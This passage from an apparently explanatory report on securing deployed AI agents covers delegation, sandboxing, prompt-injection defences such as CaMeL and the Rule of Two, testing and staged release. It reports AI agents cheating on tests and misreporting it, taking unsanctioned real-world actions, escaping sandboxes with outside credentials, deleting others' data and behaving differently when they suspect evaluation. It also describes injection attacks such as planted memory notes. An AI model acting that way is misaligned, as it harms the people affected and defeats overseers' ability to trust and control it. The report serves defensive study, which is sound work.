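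Sub-agents complicate this further. Suppose the director asks an agent for a report, the agent creates a second one to collect figures, and the second creates a third to query a database. The database receives a request from an agent that didn't exist a minute ago. Checking the request requires evidence that the director started the chain and that no agent passed on more authority than it had. The agencies recommend recording every grant of authority in the chain, setting an expiry time for each, and prohibiting unapproved delegation. IMDA notes that the industry is still developing standards for this.

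Tighter delegation can also make agents complete fewer tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, to test a system that enforces permissions between agents. The system lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for some of the blocked actions.

### Separate environments, sandboxes and networks

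A credential for the test environment should not work in production. Separate accounts and networks isolate production from testing only if the test agent can't read a file that contains a production token, as it could at PocketOS. Test data also needs protection, because many companies test on copies of real customer records, and a leak of those copies exposes customers' information.

In its OpenClaw study, IMDA warns that a basic container, a common lightweight sandbox, may not be enough to isolate an agent. Containers share parts of the host's operating system, and programs can sometimes escape from them. IMDA advises running OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine, with limits on outbound connections. The off switch, network rules and logs should be outside the agent's reach so that it can't disable them.

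A deployer can limit an agent's outbound connections by routing them all through a proxy that permits only approved destinations, limits how often the agent calls them and records each request. Data can still leak through an approved destination. For example, if the agent is allowed to use a public code-hosting site, an attacker can tell it to post confidential files there. The restrictions may also not be in effect, as in the exercises where a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's models to the open internet.

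### Approved tools and vendors' platforms

An approved list limits the agent to tools that somebody has reviewed. The list should specify versions, since an update can make a harmless tool harmful. The Five Eyes agencies also warn about malicious tools published under names similar to those of legitimate ones, and about agents favouring tools with persuasive descriptions. On ClawHub, an open marketplace where users share add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, the security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills by 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February, according to IMDA.

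Tools that are safe individually can be dangerous together. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a file assistant that can run only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injected instruction could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. To prevent this, the deployer would have to restrict which folders the assistant can access as well as which commands it can run.

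Companies that buy software with built-in agents have less control over the agents' tools. According to IMDA, MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, confines such agents to their vendors' own platforms by default. Each vendor has presumably tested its agent within its own product, but perhaps not on actions that involve other products. Under MSD's rule, an agent in a sales platform could update sales records but not fetch files from the company's research systems.

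MSD also sorts agents into five levels of agency, with stricter review at higher levels. Before enabling the higher levels, it is building a gateway to enforce policy on each action. The case study reports no incident figures, so it doesn't show how much the confinement reduces risk. An agent can still do damage inside its own platform, which matters most where that platform holds sensitive data.

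### Caps on amount, rate and total

A cap limits the damage from a wrong action even if nobody detects that the action is wrong. Suppose an agent buys office supplies, with a limit of €200 per order and ten orders an hour. It could still spend €48,000 in a day. A daily cap could reduce that to €1,000. If the agent starts ordering wrongly on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, the loss could still reach €4,000, because the daily allowance resets at midnight.

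A cap on the daily total also limits what thieves gain by splitting their claims, as with the retailer's refunds. Capping each agent separately can fail, because an agent that creates ten sub-agents then has eleven allowances. The cap should therefore apply to the budget or the bank account. Deployers also need caps on things other than money, such as records deleted, emails sent or computing time. A limit on messages would have ended the nine-day conversation between two agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study.

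### Containing prompt injection

Permissions and caps limit what a hijacked agent can do. Other designs are meant to keep planted text from directing the agent's powers, on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey such text.

David C recommends that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The retailer's agent would then have only a customer's rights while it read that customer's email. It could look up the customer's orders and file a refund request, but the customer could already do both on the website, so a hidden instruction would gain an attacker nothing. The privileges have to stay low for as long as the text remains in the agent's context. Software also has to track who wrote what, which is difficult when an employee pastes a stranger's email into an internal document.

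Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

A spammer can steal an inbox through an email assistant only if the assistant reads mail from untrusted senders, has access to private data, and can send mail to untrusted recipients. The deployer can prevent the theft by removing any one of these properties. An agent that needs all three at once requires human approval or another reliable check.

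The limit applies to each session separately, so an attacker can get around it through the agent's memory. IMDA describes an attack on OpenClaw that plants two harmless-looking notes at different times. One is an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the other is an instruction to export any data gathered this way to an outside backup. Weeks later, the agent could follow both notes and leak the data in a session where it reads no untrusted content.

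Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. A coding agent that reads only its company's files and can change production satisfies the rule but could still delete the database.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. They propose restricting agents to narrower tasks so that untrusted text an agent has read can't trigger a harmful action. Their six patterns restrict agents to different degrees.

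| Pattern | How it works | Remaining weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can't handle requests that nobody anticipated |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | The text can change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified |
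| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | The second model can return false or harmful content |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the outside text | The text can still change the content the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | It doesn't protect against malicious text in the data that remains |

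The patterns suit work whose steps are known in advance. An agent looking for a bug in a program usually chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so a fixed plan would make it much less capable.

### CaMeL on one email task

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with checks on where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts, and an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues helps show how they work. A user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, but an attacker has sent the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox.

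1. A planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but no calendar entries. It writes a three-line program: read today's calendar, have another model format it, and email the result to John.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the first line. It stores the entries and tags them with their source and with who may read them.
3. A quarantined model formats the entries. It reads the hidden instruction and may even obey it, but it has no tools and can only return text. The interpreter tags that text as coming from the calendar.
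4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that examines the tool, the inputs and their tags. John's address came from the user, and the policy lets John see the calendar, so the email goes out.

The inbox stays private because the program has no line that forwards it, and the hidden text can't add one. The attacker can still change what John reads, for example by inserting a false meeting.

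The tags matter if the user asks the agent to send the schedule to whoever organised the first meeting. The address then comes from the calendar, where an attacker can plant one. The program is the same, but the policy can block the email because the address is tagged as coming from an untrusted source.

CaMeL thus guarantees that outside text can't add an action to the plan, but the text can still influence which planned actions happen. If the program is written to phone John when a meeting is marked urgent, a false entry can trigger the call. The guarantee assumes a trustworthy request and a correct interpreter, and protecting the data depends on well-chosen policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also gives an example in which CaMeL's tagging misses information that leaks through a branch the program doesn't take.

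### What later tests found

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original 2025 evaluations on AgentDojo as showing that CaMeL was much more secure than three common defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Tests from 2026 confirm the security but often show a larger drop.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the system the paper proposes, let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks. Its developers had an interest in that comparison, and adapting CaMeL may have hurt its performance. However, *AutoDojo* (2026) similarly found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models.

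Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over to systems in which one agent delegates to others. They asked a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarised it, both as planned. But the second agent included the summary in its message to the third, which treated the entire message as its user's request. The third agent's planner therefore treated the hidden instruction as legitimate and added the email to its program.

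Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses to put any tool's output into the instructions. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks per model and setup. These are the shares that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
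| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. The tests used no data policies, which could block more tasks.

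In these figures, CaMeL prevents almost no additional attacks on the strongest models and lowers their performance by 13 points. But the benchmark replays known attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero doesn't show immunity to attackers who adapt. The reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is that its guarantee doesn't depend on anybody having tested the right attack. That matters a lot for an agent that handles payments, but little for one that summarises public news.

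*CaMeLoT*, one of two other follow-ups that extend the design, checks the whole program before it runs. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT can reject a program that lacks the approval step, whereas CaMeL would detect the problem only when the program reached the disconnection. The check is conservative and may reject some safe programs.

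*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, using 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Adding a cross-check raised this to 6.57 times, and a fake cookie banner still fooled the agent.

### What the limits cost

OpenClaw became popular largely because it needs little setup and has access to a user's files, messages and applications. The same defaults make it risky. It inherits all the rights of the account that installs it, including access to stored passwords and keys. It may take instructions from anyone in a shared channel. Its logs go to a temporary folder that the computer clears on restart. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over 100 in the second-highest severity class and more than ten in the highest. But the project had issued over 100 updates by then.

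IMDA advises against using the open-source version for critical systems. Elsewhere, it recommends several narrow agents instead of one powerful one, dedicated accounts, and tighter settings than the defaults. It accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), repeats IMDA's central point that granting such access should be "an intentional decision" and not the result of overlooked settings.

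Limits that are too tight also create risk, because people under pressure look for ways around them, like the programmers who let Claude Code work without asking permission. Suppose a company makes its approved agent safer by preventing it from opening spreadsheets from suppliers. An employee with a deadline may then paste the figures into a personal account with another AI service, where the data is less safe because none of the company's permissions, caps or logs apply.

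A deployer can reduce that temptation by recording which legitimate tasks its limits block and how often. If employees need supplier spreadsheets every day, the company could have a model without tools extract the figures and return only numbers. A hidden instruction in a spreadsheet could then falsify a figure but could not send anything out of the company.

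## Testing and staged release

Before an agent goes into production, the deployer needs evidence that it does its job and that the limits on it work. Tests provide some of that evidence. A staged release, which adds users, tools and autonomy step by step, provides more, but it exposes some real customers or systems to an agent whose reliability is still uncertain.

### What to test

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes the whole task accurately, follows policy, uses its tools correctly, and copes with errors and unusual cases. The deployer also has to test the agent's resistance to attack and the controls themselves. For the retailer's refund agent, the tests could look like this:

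| What to test | Example | The agent or control passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Emails from past cases | The refund matches the one an experienced employee would give |
| Adherence to policy | A claim for $150, above the $100 cap | The agent passes the case to an employee |
| Use of tools | A customer with two similar orders | The agent looks up both and refunds the right one, once |
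| Response to errors | The payment provider takes a refund but sends no confirmation | The agent checks the payment's status before trying again |
| Resistance to attack | Hidden text that asks for a refund to a new account | The agent requests no such refund |
| Controls | A tester orders a $101 refund and tries to delete a record, using the agent's account | The software rejects both |

The test in the last row bypasses the model. If the agent never attempts a refund above $100 during testing, testers won't learn whether the cap works or is even switched on. They can find out in minutes by sending the forbidden requests directly, and can also try a payment in another currency or several small payments that together exceed the daily limit.

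Testers should determine each result from the payment system's records, not from the agent's closing message. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that models which had cheated in its cybersecurity tests often did not admit it when questioned.

### Whole workflows, run repeatedly

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, for example by opening other customers' orders before it refunds the correct amount. IMDA therefore recommends checking the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final output. Testing each part separately also misses faults in how the parts work together, such as the double refund caused by the warehouse's overnight updates.

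One successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that mishandles a particular email 1% of the time still has about a 60% chance of passing 50 tests in a row. IMDA suggests repeating tests with the same input and with small variations of it.

Agents that work together also need testing together, because testing one agent at a time would miss cheating that spreads between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

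The test environment should resemble production, but IMDA warns against giving an agent access too early to tools that affect the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an example of this danger. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

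AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Before resuming, it tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It later tested another model, GPT-6 Astra, in scenarios simulated entirely by AI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A full simulation can't hurt anyone, but the agent may notice that it isn't real. The retailer could simulate only part of the environment, using real past emails stripped of personal details, a copy of the order database, and a payment service that moves no money.

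### Two trials in Singapore

City Developments Limited (CDL), a property company, has an internal agent that answers employees' questions about the business. CDL considered data leakage a key risk, so Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested whether users could obtain information they had no right to see. IMDA describes the design of the test.

Knovel set up a matrix of seven user accounts and four data domains, including property and finance. Testers logged in to a restricted account and gradually steered a conversation towards a forbidden domain. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask indirect questions that led to a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those an authorised account received, so it could recognise leaked information even without an obvious breach. Testers also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own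 instructions and tool calls, to see whether it would correct them or fill in the gaps.

A small team can test all 28 combinations in the matrix, though not every possible conversation. If an agent leaks data in one out of 20 conversations for a given combination, testing that combination once will usually miss the leak. Where possible, the deployer should also query the database directly with each account's permissions. If the database blocks the query, the agent can't obtain the data through that account, whatever the prompt.

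In the other trial, Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA tested computer-use agents on three possible government tasks: checking the quality of digital services, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance. They found several faults that a test of the model alone could easily have missed.

In the chatbot task, the agent had to enter prompts based on real attempts to break chatbots' rules. It handled varied languages and formats well, but because it relied on screenshots, it struggled to reproduce longer responses accurately. The testers also built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions for the agent. The agent sometimes obeyed them and visited arbitrary web addresses. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted websites would block most such visits.

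In the social assistance task, the testers gave the agent relevant information mixed with unnecessary personal details, and it included the unnecessary details in a significant number of cases. In its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes considered these details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it received. A clearer instruction could address each of these faults. The trial was run to learn how to test such agents, and IMDA's summary gives no failure rates.

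### Inferring a failure rate from clean runs

Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent 1,000 times without a failure. If the agent fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, then:

Chance of n clean runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, the retailer sets this chance to 5% and solves for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so n × p is about 3:

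95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. An agent that fails this often would pass the test one time in 20, and would then fail in about 360 of the retailer's 120,000 cases a year. The 95% refers to the method, which gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. It doesn't mean this agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

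| Clean runs | Upper bound | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 360 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 36 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.6 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.012 |

The last two rows show the retailer's estimates of how often its order database would be deleted, before and after controls. To show by testing alone that the rate before controls was below 1 in 200,000, the retailer would need 600,000 clean runs, equal to five years of customer emails. Showing the rate after controls would require 250 years' worth. After a full year of live use without a deletion, the upper bound on the rate is still three deletions a year.

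Limiting the damage from a failure is often more practical than proving that the failure is rare. With working backups, a deletion costs the retailer $20,000 instead of $500,000, and staff can test the backups by restoring the database. The retailer would need 15 million clean runs to show that deletions are rare enough to justify the same 25-fold reduction in expected loss. Damage limitation doesn't work for every harm, though. Nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again, so it is better to keep such records away from the agent.

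If one run in 1,000 fails, the upper bound rises to about 0.47%, or 570 failures a year. A team that keeps adjusting the agent and repeating the test until no run fails may get that result by chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 such tests. After a repair, the team should test the agent on new cases, since success on the old ones may show only that it fixed those particular failures.

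### Where the bound doesn't apply

The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble production. If the retailer tests 50 emails 20 times each, it has 1,000 runs but knows about only 50 emails. Cases from March may be a poor guide to December, when customers return gifts they didn't buy. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful if agents share memory or can see one another's work, as they could in Vaid's experiments.

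Testers also have to notice every failure. If they notice only half, 1,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, or 720 failures a year. AISI uses an AI model to look for cheating in its test records and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds ways to cheat into its tasks so that software can automatically detect their use. The retailer could similarly add a fake customer record that no refund requires and log every attempt to open it.

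None of this covers an attacker, because the bound assumes that harmful inputs turn up by chance. Suppose one email wording in a million makes the agent redirect a refund. A test with 1,000 ordinary emails would almost certainly miss it, and a customer would send it by chance about once in eight years. But an attacker who finds the wording can make the agent redirect a refund with every email.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) includes results from a November competition in which people tried to break models' safeguards. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. If attempts were independent, someone attacking the most resistant model 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and the injection rates reported earlier varied greatly with the attacker.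 Tests of resistance therefore need skilled attackers who can adapt, and testers should report how many attempts those attackers made.

### Published rates of misbehaviour

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

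Cheating rates differ greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026, in Ukrainian) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A 0.8% rate could also come from a model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

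Anthropic measured a different kind of misbehaviour in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The PocketOS agent did something similar.

Neither set of results gives a failure rate for a deployed agent. Both come from scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and most ordinary work may offer no such opportunity. A deployer's own controls may also stop the action. A rough estimate therefore needs four numbers:

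Expected incidents = runs × share with an opportunity × rate of misbehaviour × share that controls don't stop

Suppose one in 1,000 of the refund agent's cases exposes a usable password. At a misbehaviour rate of 3.1%, the agent would use one about four times a year, and at 39% about 47 times. If controls block nine out of ten attempts, the expected number of incidents falls to 0.4 or 4.7 a year. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the retailer would have to estimate the real one from its own inventory. Its agent might also behave differently from the one Anthropic tested because it has different instructions and tools.

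The wording of a test can change its result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess as a test of its ability, and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it didn't use the program in any of five attempts. Five runs are too few to show that the behaviour has disappeared, but the contrast suggests that many of the original "cheats" resulted from an ambiguous instruction.

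Published cheating rates are still useful for choosing between models if the same tester measured them under the same conditions. Cawley (2026) extends the concern to higher-stakes settings in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions supporting evidence from Anthropic, which found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misbehaviour. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to investigate a model further, even if the deployer's tasks are nothing like the benchmark.

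### When the model suspects a test

All these inferences assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in production, even if it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

In the worst case, an agent would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and it would never suspect one in production. If it suspected a test in 960 of 1,000 clean runs, only the other 40 would be evidence about production. The upper bound on its failure rate would then be 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%, instead of 0.3%. For the refund agent, that would mean up to 9,000 failures a year.

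The actual effect is probably smaller. An agent can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, and an email about a broken lamp looks less like a test than an alignment evaluation does. Suspicion may also matter less for honest mistakes, because an agent that misunderstands the refund policy will probably do so whether or not it thinks somebody is watching.

A model can also behave worse when it believes a situation is a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the conditions of AISI's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss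 bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation was simulated.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two explanations are improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Either could also account for the drop from 39% to 3.1% in the weakened sandbox. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

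A deployer needs to know whether the model behaves the same whether or not it detects a test, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance. The retailer could run matched cases, some with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer named "Test User", and others with realistic details. A large difference in behaviour would show that the test results are unreliable. No difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the model might detect that the realistic cases are tests too. Tests of deterministic controls avoid this problem, because a payment cap rejects any payment over the limit regardless of whether the model detects a test.

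### Releasing an agent in stages

Only live use is certain to match production conditions, so the deployer should begin it where mistakes do little harm. IMDA suggests controlling a gradual release by who uses the agent, which tools it has, and which systems it can affect. The deployer can also increase the agent's autonomy gradually, for example by requiring approval for every action at first and later only for the most serious ones.

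GovTech released coding agents this way. In October 2025 it introduced two, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and in April 2026 it added Claude Code. It first tested for common failures and threats, including manipulation and compromised tool connections, and put controls in place. IMDA's case study describes the limits on the first phase:

- **Users:** Only GovTech's own employees could use the agents. They were a smaller group than developers across the whole government, and GovTech could train them.
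- **Tools:** The agents could use their built-in abilities but could not connect to servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools and data.
- **Systems:** Developers could use the agents only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access.

This gave GovTech's developers much of the benefit early, while GovTech watched for problems and prepared controls for later features. Blocking MCP removed one route for outside text to reach the agents and one way for the agents to affect other systems. It would not have stopped an agent from using a token left in a developer's files. The case study includes no failure figures.

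Each new stage of a release needs its own evidence, because a successful early stage can create too much confidence. The trained employees who take part in an early stage may write clearer requests and notice more mistakes than later users. Attackers may also ignore a pilot in which they can steal only a few dollars, then take an interest once the limits rise.

### When to move forward or back

The deployer should decide on the criteria before each stage begins, because a team that is already pleased with its agent may find reasons to excuse a poor result. The retailer could use four stages:

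| Stage | Cases | What the agent may do | Evidence required for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies of live emails | Propose refunds, without access to the payment tool | Proposals match employees' decisions about as often as employees match each other; all controls pass their tests |
| 2 | 10% of live cases | Issue refunds after an employee approves each one | Proposals contain no more mistakes than employees' own refunds |
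| 3 | 10% of live cases | Issue refunds up to $20 alone | The same standard, based on checks of completed refunds; no unauthorised action |
| 4 | All live cases | Issue refunds up to $100 alone | No further stage; checks continue |

In the second stage, the retailer should count the agent's mistaken proposals, including those that employees correct. If it counted only the mistakes that reached customers, it would be measuring the employees and the agent together, and would learn little about how the agent would perform alone.

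The length of a stage should depend on the number of cases handled rather than a fixed period. Suppose employees make mistakes in 1% of refunds, and the retailer wants 95% confidence that the agent does no worse. The agent receives 10% of live cases, or 1,000 a month. If it makes five mistakes in the first month, its observed error rate is 0.5%, but the upper bound on its true rate is about 1.05%, just above the employees' 1%. If it has made 15 mistakes after three months, the observed rate is still 0.5%, but the upper bound has fallen to about 0.8%, so the agent meets the standard.

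No release stage lasts long enough to show that a catastrophic failure is rare, so the retailer should instead require evidence that the agent's account can't delete or overwrite orders and that staff have recently restored a backup of the order database.

Returning the agent to an earlier stage should require much less evidence than advancing it. A single refund to an account that doesn't match the original purchase should send the agent back to the second stage at once, because a control that should have made that payment impossible has failed. Missing logs are also a reason to go back, since the retailer can no longer tell whether the agent meets the standard.

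The retailer needs a numerical limit for small mistakes so that it doesn't react to random variation. If the agent's true error rate is still 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 checked refunds would contain 12 or more mistakes less than 1% of the time. Twelve mistakes is therefore a reasonable trigger for returning to employee approval while somebody investigates.

The retailer can switch back to employees only if enough of them still know how to handle refunds and have time to do it. At full volume, the agent handles about 330 cases a day. If an employee needs five minutes for each, replacing the agent would take more than 27 hours of work a day, or about four full-time employees. The retailer should try switching back once before the final stage, while the agent still handles only a tenth of the cases.

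Reducing the agent's permissions also doesn't remove any instructions a fraudster has planted in the case notes. Before letting the agent issue refunds alone again, staff should inspect or delete the notes it has written since the problem began.

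## Human approval, monitoring and recovery

An agent can make errors while staying within its limits. For example, the retailer's agent could refund $90 to a customer who kept the goods, because the amount is below the $100 cap and no permission blocks it. To deal with such errors, a deployer can have a person approve certain actions beforehand, monitor the agent as it works, and prepare to stop it and repair the damage.

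### Which actions need approval

IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. Its examples include editing sensitive data, deleting data permanently, making a payment, and choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own limits, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

Applied literally, these criteria cover too many actions. IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, but a customer-service agent sends messages all day. The retailer could let its agent confirm deliveries without approval and require it only for messages that admit fault or promise money.

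The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval, so ordinary software should enforce the approval rule. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Reviewers need enough information to disagree with the agent, because they can't tell from its summary alone whether the summary is wrong. IMDA advises short approval requests that make the risk clear, rather than long logs. A yes or no is enough for access to a database, but a reviewer may need to edit a complex plan, and a high-risk action may call for a written justification. For a $400 refund, the retailer's reviewer should see the customer's email, the order, any photograph, and the proposed refund account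 beside the one used for the original payment.

Reviewers also need to know the subject. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, trains recruiters to recognise candidates its agents may misjudge, such as people with unusual career paths.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default if no reviewer answers. This would delay a customer's refund, but if an agent has just detected a thief in a customer's account, waiting could be more dangerous than acting. For these cases, the deployer can authorise a reversible step in advance, such as freezing the account until a person looks at it.

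### CodeBuddy's permissions

CodeBuddy is a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent developed for its engineers. It can write, test and deploy code, and its default permissions depend on the type of action, according to IMDA's case study.

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| Run a shell command | Approval, which can last permanently for a project or command |
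| Make a network request | Approval |
| Use an outside tool through MCP | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a user first connects a server |

Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. A prototype without production credentials may justify looser rules for routine edits, while a project with access to secrets or live systems needs stricter ones.

CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, it proposes a database backup command and explains that it will copy the database, compress the copy and save it under today's date, without changing the original. A user can understand the explanation much faster than the command itself. But a careful reviewer might also want to know that the backup contains all the data in the original, so its safety depends on who can open the backup folder. The explanation also doesn't mention that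 the command can lock tables while it copies them, which could hold up a busy live system.

Permanently approving a shell command saves many interruptions, but it also approves future uses in circumstances the user can't foresee. Tencent's CodeBuddy partly addresses this by checking commands that resemble approved ones. For example, if a user has approved fetching a documentation page and a later command also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again. Letting an agent read files without restriction is also a weakness if a file contains a production token, as one did at PocketOS.

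### Whether people read what they approve

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention, and they may approve a bad action without reading it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily, even when there is evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias may read a bad request and still assume the agent is right.

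Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have created a rule that approves some shell commands automatically.

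Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

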